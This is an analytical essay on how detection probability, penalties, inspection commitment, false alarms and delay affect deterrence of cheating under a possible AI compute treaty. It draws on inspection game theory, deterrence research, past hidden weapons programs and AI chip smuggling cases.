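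A detection probability of *p* can deter gains from cheating of up to *p* / (1 − *p*) times the penalty. A 50% chance of detection deters gains up to the size of the penalty, a 90% chance up to nine times the penalty, and a 99% chance up to 99 times.

Some of the penalty comes from detection itself. A hidden site with 10,000 H100e would cost about $380 million at Epoch AI's rate, and a cheater who had to give it up would lose that money even if nobody imposed sanctions. This loss is too small to deter a state that hopes to gain far more. If a cheater lost nothing when caught, *b* would be zero and no detection probability below 100% would deter cheating.

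The *p* in this formula is the chance of finding a particular violation before the violator benefits from it, so a detection rate such as Epoch AI's 25% can't be used as *p*.

The condition shows how much the choice between three inspections and seven mattered. Suppose seismographs recorded 100 suspicious tremors a year (an invented number) and inspectors visited some of them at random. One secret test would face a 3% chance of detection with three inspections and a 7% chance with seven. The penalty would have to be about 32 times the gain with three inspections and 13 times with seven, so neither number would deter a single valuable test unless the consequences were severe. For a series of ten tests, the chances rise to about 27% and 53%. With seven inspections, a penalty slightly smaller than the gain from the whole series would then be enough, but with three it would have to be 2.7 times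 the gain. The four extra inspections could therefore have helped deter a test program. Real inspectors would have done better than these figures because they would have gone to the most suspicious tremors first.

If a state has several ways to cheat, the condition has to hold for each. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put more effort where cheating is more profitable.

According to Avenhaus, arms control officials have often complained that such models treat a state as a possible cheat even after it has ratified a treaty. He replies that showing that compliance is a state's best choice requires working out what the state would get by breaking the treaty.

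### When inspections are costly

The condition treats *p* as fixed, but inspectors choose how often to inspect. Suppose an inspection costs *c* and always finds any cheating early enough to prevent harm worth *h*, which is more than *c*. The table lists the inspector's result first and the state's second.

| | State complies | State cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −*c*, 0 | −*c*, −*b* |
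| Inspector does not inspect | 0, 0 | −*h*, *g* |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the state complies, and the inspections waste money. If the inspector then stops, the state cheats, and the inspector wants to start again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone, the inspector inspects and the state cheats at random, each with a specific probability.

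The inspector's rate must leave the state with nothing to gain or lose by cheating, because otherwise the state would always comply or always cheat. That rate is the *p* from the deterrence condition, *g* / (*g* + *b*). The state's rate of cheating, *q*, must likewise make the inspector indifferent. An inspection costs *c*, and going without one costs *qh* on average, so

*q* = *c* / *h*

If an inspection costs 1 and prevents harm worth 20, the state cheats 5% of the time. When the penalty equals the gain, the inspector inspects 50% of the time. If the parties agree to quadruple the penalty, the inspection rate falls to 20%, but the cheating rate stays at 5% because the penalty does not appear in the formula for *q*.

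This happens because the state would stop cheating if inspections stayed at 50% after the penalty rose. The inspector would then see little point in paying for so many inspections and would cut them until cheating was worthwhile again. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the solution for any game with this structure. In that solution, each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs.

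A 5% violation rate is not very reassuring for a treaty meant to last. If it applied independently each year, there would be a 64% chance of at least one violation in 20 years.

Heavier penalties do reduce cheating when the inspector collects them. Avenhaus models ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, where the fines go to the transport association. In equilibrium, the share of passengers who ride without a ticket equals the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves the cheating. A treaty inspectorate would not normally collect fines, but a rival government might well benefit from sanctions on the state it accuses, which would give it a reason to keep looking for violations and to exaggerate them.

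### Committing to an announced rate

The inspector can escape this result by announcing an inspection rate and sticking to it. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, observed that the inspector can publish a plan, while a state that has promised to comply can't openly threaten to cheat.

Suppose the penalty for cheating equals the gain, and the inspector commits to inspecting 51% of the time. Cheating then loses the state a little on average, so it complies, and the cheating rate falls from 5% to zero. The inspector would save money by skipping inspections, but the commitment rules this out.

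Committing to an inspection rate also lowers the inspector's expected loss. Without a commitment, the expected loss in the example is 1, whether the inspector pays for an inspection or accepts a 5% chance of harm worth 20. With a commitment, the loss is the cost of inspecting about half the time, or 0.51. If the penalty is four times the gain from cheating, inspecting just over 20% of the time is enough to deter it, and the loss falls to about 0.2. Heavier penalties therefore help an inspector who can commit, because fewer inspections are needed to deter cheating.

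The commitment is hard to keep after inspectors have found nothing for years, because a government that wants to save money can point to the clean record. A treaty could help by funding the inspectorate in advance and choosing sites with a public lottery. For the lottery, von Stengel describes a roulette wheel or similar device whose odds the other side can verify.

A treaty would also need to avoid the kind of fixed quota of inspections that Moscow and Washington were arguing about. In Dresher's game the state can count the inspector's visits, so it can cheat safely once the quota is used up. In a year with three periods, one inspection and a penalty equal to the gain from cheating, the inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability 25%, in the second with 25% and in the third with 50%. If the inspector commits to this plan, the state complies until the inspection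 has been used and cheats afterwards. The inspection comes before the third period half the time, so the chance of cheating during the year is 50%.

Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections instead of a quota. If a lottery gave each period a chance of inspection just above 50%, regardless of what had happened earlier, cheating would never be worthwhile. This would take an average of about one and a half inspections a year instead of one. A treaty that allowed 50 inspections of suspicious buildings a year would have the same weakness as Dresher's quota whenever the inspectors reached the fiftieth.

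Von Stengel's version also allows a state to cheat repeatedly, for example by stealing nuclear material in small amounts until it has enough for a bomb. A state could divert chips in the same way until it had enough for a training run. If the penalty for each theft is proportional to what that theft would have gained, the best inspection rate doesn't depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, so inspectors can choose it without knowing how much is already missing.

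Committing in advance to a level of enforcement isn't always the best policy. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, study violations that the enforcer can see and partly undo, such as an oil spill from a known ship. When sanctions are low, a promise to investigate every spill equally hard deters little and wastes effort on small spills, so the enforcer does better to wait and match its effort to the size of each spill. This could apply to a visible breach, such as a late or incomplete declaration, but hardly to a hidden cluster, because inspectors can't adjust their effort to a violation they haven't seen.

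### False alarms

Real inspectors miss some cheaters and wrongly flag some compliant states. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a state is cheating, as in the example above, and that a monitoring system flags 60% of cheaters and 10% of compliant states. Out of 1,000 such states, 50 would be cheating, and the system would flag 30 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 950 compliant states, so only 30 of the 125 flagged states, or 24%, would be cheating.

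When fewer states cheat, each flag is less likely to be correct. If only 1% of states cheated, about 6% of flags would be correct, and if deterrence worked perfectly, every flag would be false. The inspectors would still have to investigate each one, since a state that expected them to ignore flags could cheat.

Punishing a state on the strength of a flag alone would also weaken deterrence, because compliance would no longer be safe. Let *α* be the chance of a false alarm and *f* the cost of one to a compliant state. Compliance is then worth −*αf* instead of zero, and Avenhaus's condition becomes

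*p* ≥ (*g* + *αf*) / (*g* + *b*)

When the penalty is four times the gain from cheating, deterrence requires a 20% chance of detection. A 10% false alarm rate raises that requirement to 28% if a wrongly accused state suffers the full penalty. The requirement stays close to 20% if an investigation clears the state quickly and *f* is small.

As in the search for buildings, a second check would remove most of the false flags. Suppose that a follow-up inspection confirms 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones. That would leave 27 of the 30 flagged cheaters and about one compliant state, so about 97% of confirmed flags would be correct. The overall detection probability would fall from 60% to 54%, which is still enough to deter cheating when the penalty equals the gain. This works only if the flagged state lets the inspectors in or a refusal counts as a violation under the treaty.

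Inspectors can also reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before they flag a violation, but they will then miss more violations. Avenhaus shows that, if the inspector announces this standard in advance, the best choice is the lowest false alarm rate at which the state no longer gains from cheating. The state then complies, and both sides tolerate some false alarms because deterrence requires it.

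### Delay

A small monthly chance of detection adds up over a long project. If inspectors have a 5% chance of finding a covert project each month, independently of earlier months, they have a 46% chance of finding it within a year and a 71% chance within two. At this rate, the chance of detection reaches the 20% needed in the easiest of the three cases above after about four months, 50% after 14 months, and 91% after 47 months.

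Only the chance of detection before the state secures its advantage counts toward deterrence. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, and inspectors would have about a 5% chance of finding it in that time. A cluster of 10,000 would need nine and a half months for the same run, which raises the chance to 39%. These figures assume the same monthly chance of detection for both clusters. The larger one would be easier to find in any given month, but its monthly chance would have to be about eight times as high to match the smaller cluster's 39%.

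A covert project has to obtain chips and prepare a building before training starts, which gives inspectors more time to detect it. If this preparation took a year and was as easy to notice as the training itself, the chance of finding the larger cluster before it finished training would rise from 5% to 49%. Inspectors would have less of this extra time if the state had hidden chips before the treaty began.

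For nuclear material, the IAEA has set critical times for detection based on how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts. Avenhaus and Krieger report that these times range from seven days for metallic plutonium to one year for low-enriched uranium. A finished cluster of hidden chips, like plutonium, would need to be detected quickly because it could be ready to train a forbidden model at once. A stockpile of uninstalled chips would leave inspectors more time.

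Late detection is still useful when the gain builds up gradually, for example if a state secretly runs AI models for paying customers. Rothenstein and Zamir's *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* models harm that grows in proportion to the time before detection. Avenhaus considers a year that ends with an inspection certain to find any cheating. If a full year of cheating is worth *d*, the penalty must be at least *d* to deter it. Adding a perfect inspection after six months cuts the necessary penalty to *d*/2, because a state can then cheat for at most half a year before being caught.

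If the extra inspection has only a 60% chance of finding the violation, the necessary penalty is 0.625*d*, and the best time to inspect is after four and a half months. The inspector goes earlier because a state that starts cheating in January has a 40% chance of escaping detection at that inspection.

A chance of detection doesn't deter cheating when the gain arrives all at once and can't be reversed. If a single training run gives a state the model it wanted, finding the cluster a month later may let others punish the state but won't take the model away.

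### A decisive gain from cheating

Some people expect advanced AI to give whoever builds it first a lasting military and economic lead. If that lead is worth 100 times the penalty, the detection probability must be at least 99% to deter cheating. A search on land seems unable to achieve that if secrecy can defeat every method at once. In the earlier example with a 30% chance of such secrecy, the probability could never exceed 70%, which would deter cheating only if the gain were no more than about 2.3 times the penalty.

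However, *g* should be the state's expected gain, not the size of the prize. If a prize is worth ten times the penalty but an undetected project has a 10% chance of winning it, the expected gain equals the penalty. The required detection probability then falls from 91% to 50%. The true requirement would be slightly lower, because a failed project also costs money.

Slowing down a covert project therefore helps deterrence even if it doesn't make the project easier to find. Anything that makes success less valuable also helps, such as permitted AI systems that are already more capable than what the project could build. A long halt removes this second protection, and the gain from cheating may grow as algorithms improve. The same inspections and penalties might deter cheating in a treaty's first year but not in its tenth.

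The War on the Rocks article adds that a state with a large lead may not want an agreement, because monitoring would warn its rival. It argues that an agreement is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. On this view, the leader is unlikely to sign in the most dangerous case for deterrence, where a small lead is decisive and everyone knows it. The problem is therefore less common among treaties that exist, but a state's expectations could change after it signs.

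### Punishment that the cheater doubts

No court can force a great power to pay a penalty, so *b* depends on what other governments would actually do. Suppose a state thinks that they would punish a detected violation only with probability *s*, and would otherwise let it keep what it had gained. The condition becomes

*ps* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *b*)

If a state is sure that detection would bring a penalty of ten times its gain from cheating, a 9% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If it sees only a 10% chance that the penalty would be imposed after detection, the required chance of detection rises to 91%. A penalty of only twice the gain would require 33% if the state were sure of it. Negotiators would therefore do better to agree on a modest response that they would carry out than to threaten an extreme one.

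The most believable response may be for the other side to resume its own AI development, because it would want to do so anyway for its own safety, whereas trade sanctions would also hurt its companies. The War on the Rocks article cites the cost of such an emergency mobilization as one reason a state might prefer mutual warning to secrecy. It also recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what will follow.

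This response is weaker if the cheater is already far ahead when it is caught. The response also ends the agreement, so the other side might hesitate to use it over a small violation. A treaty could include lesser penalties for small violations, such as extra inspections or a temporary cut in the number of chips the cheater may buy.

### Misjudging the risk

A state decides whether to cheat based on its own estimate of the detection probability, which may be wrong. Suppose the true probability is 60% and the penalty equals the gain. Cheating would be a mistake, but a government that put the risk at 30% would do it anyway. If governments' estimates were spread evenly between 30% and 90%, the average would be correct, but a third of governments would put the risk below the 50% needed to deter them.

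Large covert projects also come from people who believe in them. Officials who think the risk of detection is too high may never propose one, so the estimate of that risk that reaches a head of state could easily be too low. Determining whether people respond to the true risk or to their impression of it requires experiments and field data.

Governments can correct a rival's low estimate of the chance of detection by showing what their inspectors and intelligence services can find. But revealing a method often helps the other side avoid it. If a state learns that satellites are looking for cooling towers, for example, it will hide the heat another way. One compromise is to publish the results of blind trials without explaining how the inspectors found the sites.

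A cheater can sometimes estimate the risk of detection fairly well. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a monitoring system for declared data centers, points out that a state could build a copy of the equipment, practice its attacks in secret, and then use only those that had worked reliably. Inspectors who calculated *p* from their own tests might be too confident, because they would face an attack the state had already chosen for its success.

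### Whether anyone can act on a flag

The same draft draws on a model from cryptography in which an attacker wants to avoid being exposed as a cheat. Such an attacker has to escape detection on every attempt, so even imperfect random checks could be enough to deter cheating.

The draft's system records the network traffic of AI servers. The verifier receives only hashes of the data, which are short codes that change if anybody alters the original. Later the verifier can pick records at random and ask the data center's owner to put the originals into a secure testing environment, which reports whether the work was permitted. If a hash doesn't match its original, the cause could be an attempt to cheat, a software error, or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, and the mismatch doesn't show which.

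Critics of automated monitoring can reasonably worry that governments will respond to mismatches too harshly or too leniently. If governments treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, and the draft cites the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons as a warning. If they accept technical explanations too easily, a cheater can use them as an excuse. Suppose monitoring detects 60% of violations but the cheater can explain away half of the resulting flags. The effective probability of detection falls to 30%, which deters cheating only when the gain is up to 0.43 times the penalty, instead of 1.5 times.

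According to the draft, such a system would screen millions of workloads a day. If it checked two million a day and one in a million failed by accident, it would raise about 730 false flags a year, too many for any government to treat each one as a diplomatic crisis.

Large violations would still stand out. If 1% of the checked workloads were forbidden jobs and each caused a mismatch, there would be 20,000 flags a day instead of two. Inspectors could see that accidents couldn't explain so many, even without knowing the cause of any particular mismatch. One forbidden job a week would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary faults. How much this matters depends on whether violations this small could add up to something dangerous.

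For unclear cases, the draft proposes that both sides test the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, and agree on a series of steps that reveal more information until they can tell whether the cause was an error or cheating. This seems like a good approach in principle, and is another form of the second check in the false alarm example. But nobody has yet shown that two rival governments would reach the same conclusion, and the draft lists how to attribute faults among its open questions.

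A hidden cluster would have no such monitoring, so the first sign of it would be a satellite image, a missing serial number or a report from an informant. The second check would usually be a visit.

### More assurance exposes more secrets

Visits raise Khrushchev's objection again. The War on the Rocks article takes up an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's facilities to be sure the rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it win a war. The problem is worst when forbidden and permitted work take place in the same building.

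The article draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to compare missile silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, stay in one place and are hard to mistake for anything else, so satellites can count them. Biological weapons are much harder to monitor, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and it may belong to a company with trade secrets. AI data centers are in between. They are big industrial sites that use a lot of power, but one cluster may serve customers, researchers, spies and soldiers. An inspector who checks how a cluster is used could learn where the country's bottlenecks are and how fast it could mobilize computing power in a crisis.

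Each increase in *p* in the deterrence condition burdens the state under inspection. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection is intrusive enough to deter cheating and limited enough for both sides to accept. In 1963 no level officially met both requirements, because the lowest number of inspections Washington would accept was higher than the highest number Moscow would allow.

Better technology can widen this range by revealing more about compliance and less about everything else. The monitoring system in the draft aims to do this by not letting the original data leave the owner's facility, even in encrypted form. The War on the Rocks article calls the necessary property "filterability", meaning that the inspected side should be able to verify what the other side has collected and kept. According to the article, it is conjecture that any system could achieve this against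 a hostile state.

The article also argues that progress in AI makes the problem harder. A rival can use the same analysis that detects a forbidden training run to learn other things from harmless-looking reports. A series of reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. The rival could also combine the reports with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, or store them and study them years later with better AI. A state therefore has to consider what its rival might eventually learn, and may agree to less monitoring as AI improves, even though the monitoring has become more effective.

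This argument is plausible, but the article doesn't measure how much a rival would learn, which probably varies a lot by method. Counting chips at the factory reveals little about a laboratory's work, while inspecting network traffic could reveal a great deal if the protections failed. Negotiators could start with methods that reveal little and use riskier ones only where the deterrence condition requires them.

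The drafters of an AI treaty could leave out whatever they can't verify without inspectors, as the negotiators of the test ban did in 1963. That ban still allowed underground tests. According to the U.S. State Department history, U.S. officials began preparing a series of larger underground tests in the same month that the United States signed it. An AI treaty that covered only data centers large enough for satellites to find would avoid most of the argument about spying, but it would give developers a reason to move their work into smaller ones.

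## Evidence on whether detection risk changes behavior

If inspectors can't commit to an inspection rate, a heavier penalty should lead to fewer inspections and just as much cheating. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) tested this prediction on 196 people playing for money.

### Inspection games in the laboratory

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Players earned some money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds as either inspectors or "inspectees", who could steal from each other. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could spend 5 points to check one inspectee and received 10 for catching a theft. The fine for a caught thief was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the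 lower fine and others with the higher one, to separate the effect of the fine from that of practice.

In equilibrium, inspectors should check 83% of the time under the light fine (5/6) and 20% under the heavy one (5/25). Inspectees should steal 50% of the time under either fine, because that rate depends only on the inspector's cost and reward (5/10).

Inspectors checked less often under the heavy fine, but by less than predicted. Theft also fell, and by more than inspection did. Rauhut and Junker's regression implies that the heavy fine cut the odds of a given player stealing by about 65%, so someone who had stolen in half of the rounds would steal in about a quarter.

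The players were still responding to incentives. Inspectors checked more than 20% of the time under the heavy fine, so stealing lost points on average, and less than 83% of the time under the light fine, so stealing gained points on average. At an inspection rate of 40%, for example, a theft would lose an average of 5 points under the heavy fine and gain 2.6 under the light one. Rauhut and Junker compared the results with those of simulated players who made random errors. They concluded that people misread others' behavior and choose somewhat erratically, and that heavier punishment works because of these limits.

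This is mildly encouraging, since tougher penalties may still reduce cheating even if a treaty can't guarantee its inspection rate. But the benefit could fade, because Rauhut found that people in these games do learn, though slowly, and governments would have years to do so.

*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo et al., 2014) compares fines with bonuses in a game where an employer can pay to check whether a worker is shirking. A worker caught shirking loses the wage. The employer collects any fine and pays any bonus. With an invented wage of 4 and inspection cost of 1, the predicted shirking rate is 25%. A fine of 1 lowers it to 20%, because inspecting becomes more profitable. A bonus of 1 for workers found working raises it to 40%, because having to pay the bonus gives the employer a reason not to inspect.

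Fines reduced shirking in the experiment. Bonuses worked much better than the theory predicts, perhaps because people return favors. When employers in a repeated version of the game could reward or punish workers without inspecting them first, rewards worked better than punishments. A treaty could offer rewards, such as easier access to chips for states with a clean record, but governments are unlikely to feel gratitude as a worker might.

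### Tax audits in Denmark

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, a 2010 working paper by Henrik Kleven and colleagues, describes a much larger field experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. A year later, the officials sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The audits found that people evaded tax on 37% of the income that no one else reported, but on only 0.3% of the income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall evasion rate was about 2%.

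These two rates don't prove that detection risk caused the gap between them. People who are willing to cheat may choose work that leaves no records, and auditors probably missed some of the undocumented income, so the true gap could be larger. The letters are better evidence because officials sent them at random. In the version published in 2011, Kleven and colleagues report that the letters and the earlier audits both led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither changed third-party-reported income, where there was little evasion left to deter. A letter saying an audit was certain had more effect than one giving a 50% chance.

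In a chip treaty, the owner's declaration is like self-reported income, while a factory's shipping records or a cloud provider's bills are like an employer's report. The Danish results suggest that collecting these outside records would deter far more cheating than asking owners for more detailed declarations. But a chip seller may gain much more from helping a buyer cheat than an employer gains from helping one employee. If people at the seller are part of the scheme, as alleged in the Supermicro case, the seller's records will be false too.

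### Certainty and severity of punishment

Criminologists have long argued that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. The research firm NSI (2024) ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last, and finds that people's estimates of the risk often but not always affect how much they break rules.

In the deterrence condition, raising the detection probability already deters more than raising the penalty by the same percentage, because a cheater who is caught also loses the gain. A 10% increase in the detection probability lowers the expected value of cheating twice as much as a 10% increase in the penalty if the penalty equals the gain, but only 1.25 times as much if the penalty is four times the gain. The difference appears to be larger in the crime data.

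Nagin's *Deterrence* reviews five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. Three found no deterrent effect. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on homicide. In Florida, offending hardly changed at age 18, when offenders start to face the harsher adult courts. A national survey found that young men's estimates of their chance of going to jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points at the age of majority, but found no convincing sign that they offended less.

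The other two studies did find an effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, which imposed 25 years or more for a third serious offense, people with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one. Nagin notes that the imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented. In a randomized trial, the near-certain prospect of a short stay in jail made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. Nagin takes this to mean that a penalty has to hurt but needn't be extremely harsh, and that adding years to an already long sentence achieves little.

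He also narrows the usual claim about certainty, arguing that the chance of being caught deters people more than the chance of conviction or prison afterwards. Someone can lose a job or a marriage over an arrest, whatever the court decides. The US National Institute of Justice's summary *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) adds that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes, which would also explain why raising penalties has little effect.

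Companies may be a closer comparison for both smuggling and government projects. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies of corporate crime. Neither new laws nor punitive sanctions alone had a significant deterrent effect on companies. Regulatory policy did deter them, though not in every type of study, and combinations of measures worked consistently. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend regular inspections with some cooperation and education, which is close to what a treaty inspectorate would do at declared data centers.

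States differ from these people and companies in ways that could make them either more or less responsive to detection risk. A government considering a covert project has lawyers, intelligence services and years to think, so it will know the penalties better than a car thief does and may take a severe one more seriously. But it can also study where inspectors look and build somewhere else. No police force can arrest a state, and the officials who order the project may have left office before anyone finds it. The gain from cheating could be far larger than anything in these studies, and exposure that would ruin an employee may only embarrass a great power. The evidence on states is also limited, because only a handful of governments are known to have run large weapons programs that a treaty forbade, whereas criminologists can compare thousands of offenders.

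### Weapons programs that stayed hidden

Five of the best-documented cases are listed below, with approximate figures.

| Program | Size | Years hidden | What exposed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Tens of thousands of staff | About 15 | A defector, 1989 | Private pressure, partial admission in 1992 |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Thousands of staff, several sites | About 10 | Defeat in war, a defector and inspectors, 1991 | Inspectors dismantled it |
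| Iran, Natanz | Halls for about 50,000 centrifuges | About 2 | An exile group, 2002 | Negotiations, then UN sanctions |
| Syrian reactor | One reactor, about 25 MW of heat | About 6 | Israeli intelligence, 2007 | Israel bombed it |
| Iran, Fordow | Halls for about 3,000 centrifuges | About 3 | Western intelligence, 2009 | More sanctions |

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program soon after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. The treaty had no inspectors, so the case shows how well intelligence alone could detect a huge program. A military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax in 1979, killing more than 60 people. The United States suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and much of the outside world remained unsure. The scale of the program became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes,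 defected to Britain in 1989.

IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha about twice a year while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings at the same complex. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors new powers. They followed up a defector's information and photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment as Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

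An Iranian exile group revealed Natanz in August 2002, possibly with help from an intelligence agency. The two years in the table cover only the site's construction. Iran later admitted to enrichment work going back to the mid-1980s, which inspectors had missed for about 17 years. Iran also argued that its safeguards agreement didn't yet require it to declare an unfinished plant. An AI treaty would therefore need to specify whether owners must declare a data center before its chips arrive.

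Fordow is inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about the site in September 2009, apparently because it had learned that the United States, Britain and France already knew. Those governments made it public a few days later. Their intelligence services had been watching the site for some time, so the delay before detection was shorter than three years.

Syria's reactor was in an ordinary-looking building with no cooling tower, and buried pipes brought its water from the Euphrates. The building was visible in satellite images, but the decisive evidence was photographs taken inside it, which Israeli agents reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer. Analysts who search for data centers by their cooling equipment would have the same difficulty if that equipment were hidden.

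All five were exposed by people with inside knowledge or by intelligence services that had obtained inside information, not by routine inspections of declared sites. That is somewhat discouraging for AI, because a hidden data center with 10,000 H100e might need only a few dozen staff, compared with thousands in Iraq, so fewer people could reveal it. The delays in detection are also discouraging, because a cluster of that size could exceed most of the proposed training caps within a year.

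These cases give a government little basis for predicting the penalty it would face if caught. Syria lost its reactor within months of its discovery. Iran faced sanctions, but kept Natanz running for most of the next two decades and could bargain with it. The Soviet Union faced almost no penalty, partly because Western leaders didn't want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev.

### Why the record is biased

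Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a more encouraging account. He finds that the strongest verification systems for three kinds of nuclear treaty have had no known major failures. These are the IAEA's system under agreements that let it investigate undeclared sites more easily, the US–Soviet and US–Russian missile inspections, and the worldwide sensor network that detects nuclear tests. These systems detected all of the few known attempts at serious violations, such as the development of a banned type of missile. Weaker earlier systems failed repeatedly, especially the older IAEA system, which concentrated on declared facilities. Even so, outsiders discovered the weapons programs it missed, or governments abandoned them, before any produced a bomb.

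A system that caught only one violation in ten would still have detected every known attempt if the other nine stayed secret. The delays in the table are probably also too short, for the same reason as those in the smuggling cases.

A less biased sample would include only countries whose secrets came out for some unrelated reason, such as a war or a change of government. Iraq qualifies twice. The 1991 war was fought over its invasion of Kuwait, and afterward the victors found a large nuclear program that inspectors had missed. After the 2003 invasion, American searchers found that, contrary to US intelligence claims, Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and never restarted it. This suggests that intrusive inspections and sanctions can deter a government that has cheated before, though war damage and lack of money may have mattered just as much.

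The record also omits governments that were deterred, because a leader who decides that a secret program is too risky leaves no reactor to find. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has joined a treaty against acquiring them and, as far as anyone knows, complied with it, but most of them may never have wanted a bomb. The five programs above therefore can't show how many others the risk of detection prevented.

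Regardless of these numbers, Baker suggests starting AI verification with a limited system that governments can quickly extend. Every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one, and Iraq's near success persuaded governments to give the IAEA more power. This approach is sensible if the first serious violation is survivable, as Iraq's was. If a single hidden training run could give a state a decisive lead, governments might have no chance to strengthen the system afterward.

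### Smuggling while prosecutors were bringing cases

According to Epoch AI's median estimates, the computing power of AI chips smuggled into China tripled from 2024 to 2025, and the number of chips grew by about two-thirds. Police in Singapore arrested three suspects in February 2025, and American prosecutors had several cases under way by the end of the year. At first sight, this enforcement did not deter smugglers.

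The increase is fairly likely but not certain, because the ranges for the two years overlap a lot. If the errors in the two years' estimates were independent, there would be about a 90% chance that smuggled computing power rose and a 73% chance that the number of smuggled chips did. The true chances are probably higher, because the same method produced both estimates and some of its errors should cancel.

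The computing power of all AI chips sold has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, so a threefold rise in smuggling means smugglers' share of the market grew by only about a fifth. Much of the increase in smuggling may just reflect a bigger market with faster chips.

The timing of prosecutions also makes 2025 a poor test of deterrence. Dennis counts eleven people charged in the four main US cases, all since November 2025. Most of that year's smuggled chips had already moved by then, so the charges couldn't have deterred those shipments. Data from 2026 would provide a fairer test, but nobody has published a comparable estimate for that year.

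High profits may be one reason the trade continued. A smuggler who buys chips for $10 million and sells them for $12 million gains $2 million, or loses $10 million if officers seize the shipment. Ignoring the risk of prison, smuggling is profitable on average if the chance of seizure is below 17% (2/12), or below 33% with a 50% markup. Customers can also take on some of the risk. According to *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026), Chinese buyers wired more than $50 million to fund the Gatekeeper scheme, so the smugglers may have had less of their own money at stake.

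Dennis reports that each violation carries up to 20 years in prison, which should change this calculation. If the smuggler in the first example considers arrest as bad as losing another $20 million, a 6% risk is enough to deter him. Yet many people carried on smuggling, which suggests they thought the risk was very low. This fits the criminological finding that long sentences do little when few offenders expect to be caught.

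Smugglers had reason to think they were unlikely to be caught. Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House committee that analysts and the Commerce Department had already identified the route through Southeast Asia, and that enforcement failures had kept it open. In fiscal 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had about $191 million for controls on all exports, not just chips. That is less than the value of the servers that prosecutors accuse Greg Lui alone of smuggling. BIS's handful of officers in Asia could visit only a small fraction of the buyers. The administration has since asked Congress for a large budget increase, but more money will deter smugglers only if it pays for inspections that they notice.

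Alperovitch wants BIS to make more use of civil penalties, such as fines and the loss of export privileges, because they require less proof than a criminal conviction. They would probably also be faster. But research on companies gives little reason to expect much from fines alone, and NIJ finds no evidence that raising the chance of conviction deters ordinary criminals. His other proposal, technology that reports chips' locations, looks more promising on this evidence because it would raise the chance of detection.

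Tighter rules are another possible explanation. The H20 restriction of April 2025 cut Chinese companies off from their main legal source of Nvidia chips, and the smuggled sales that the *Financial Times* reported took place over roughly the next three months. A new restriction can increase smuggling even if the risk of detection stays the same, because former legal customers turn to smugglers. However, many of the chips in that report were B200s, which had never been legal to sell to China, so the loss of the H20 can't fully explain the sales.

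Resale prices in China could help separate these explanations. If smugglers had become more afraid, they would have demanded a larger markup and sold fewer chips. If sales rose instead, a larger markup would suggest that demand had grown, as it would after a new restriction, while a smaller markup would mean that smuggling had become easier or safer. Reporters have quoted individual prices, but a test would need prices for the same chip models over many months, with US prices for comparison.

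Even a fall in smuggling after the 2026 arrests wouldn't prove that the arrests deterred anyone. Two schemes dominate Epoch AI's list of known cases, so closing them could cut the total sharply even if no other smuggler was deterred. Criminologists have the same trouble telling whether prison deters crime or only prevents it by locking up offenders. Investigators could look for deterrence by checking whether the smaller smugglers, who weren't arrested, also cut back.
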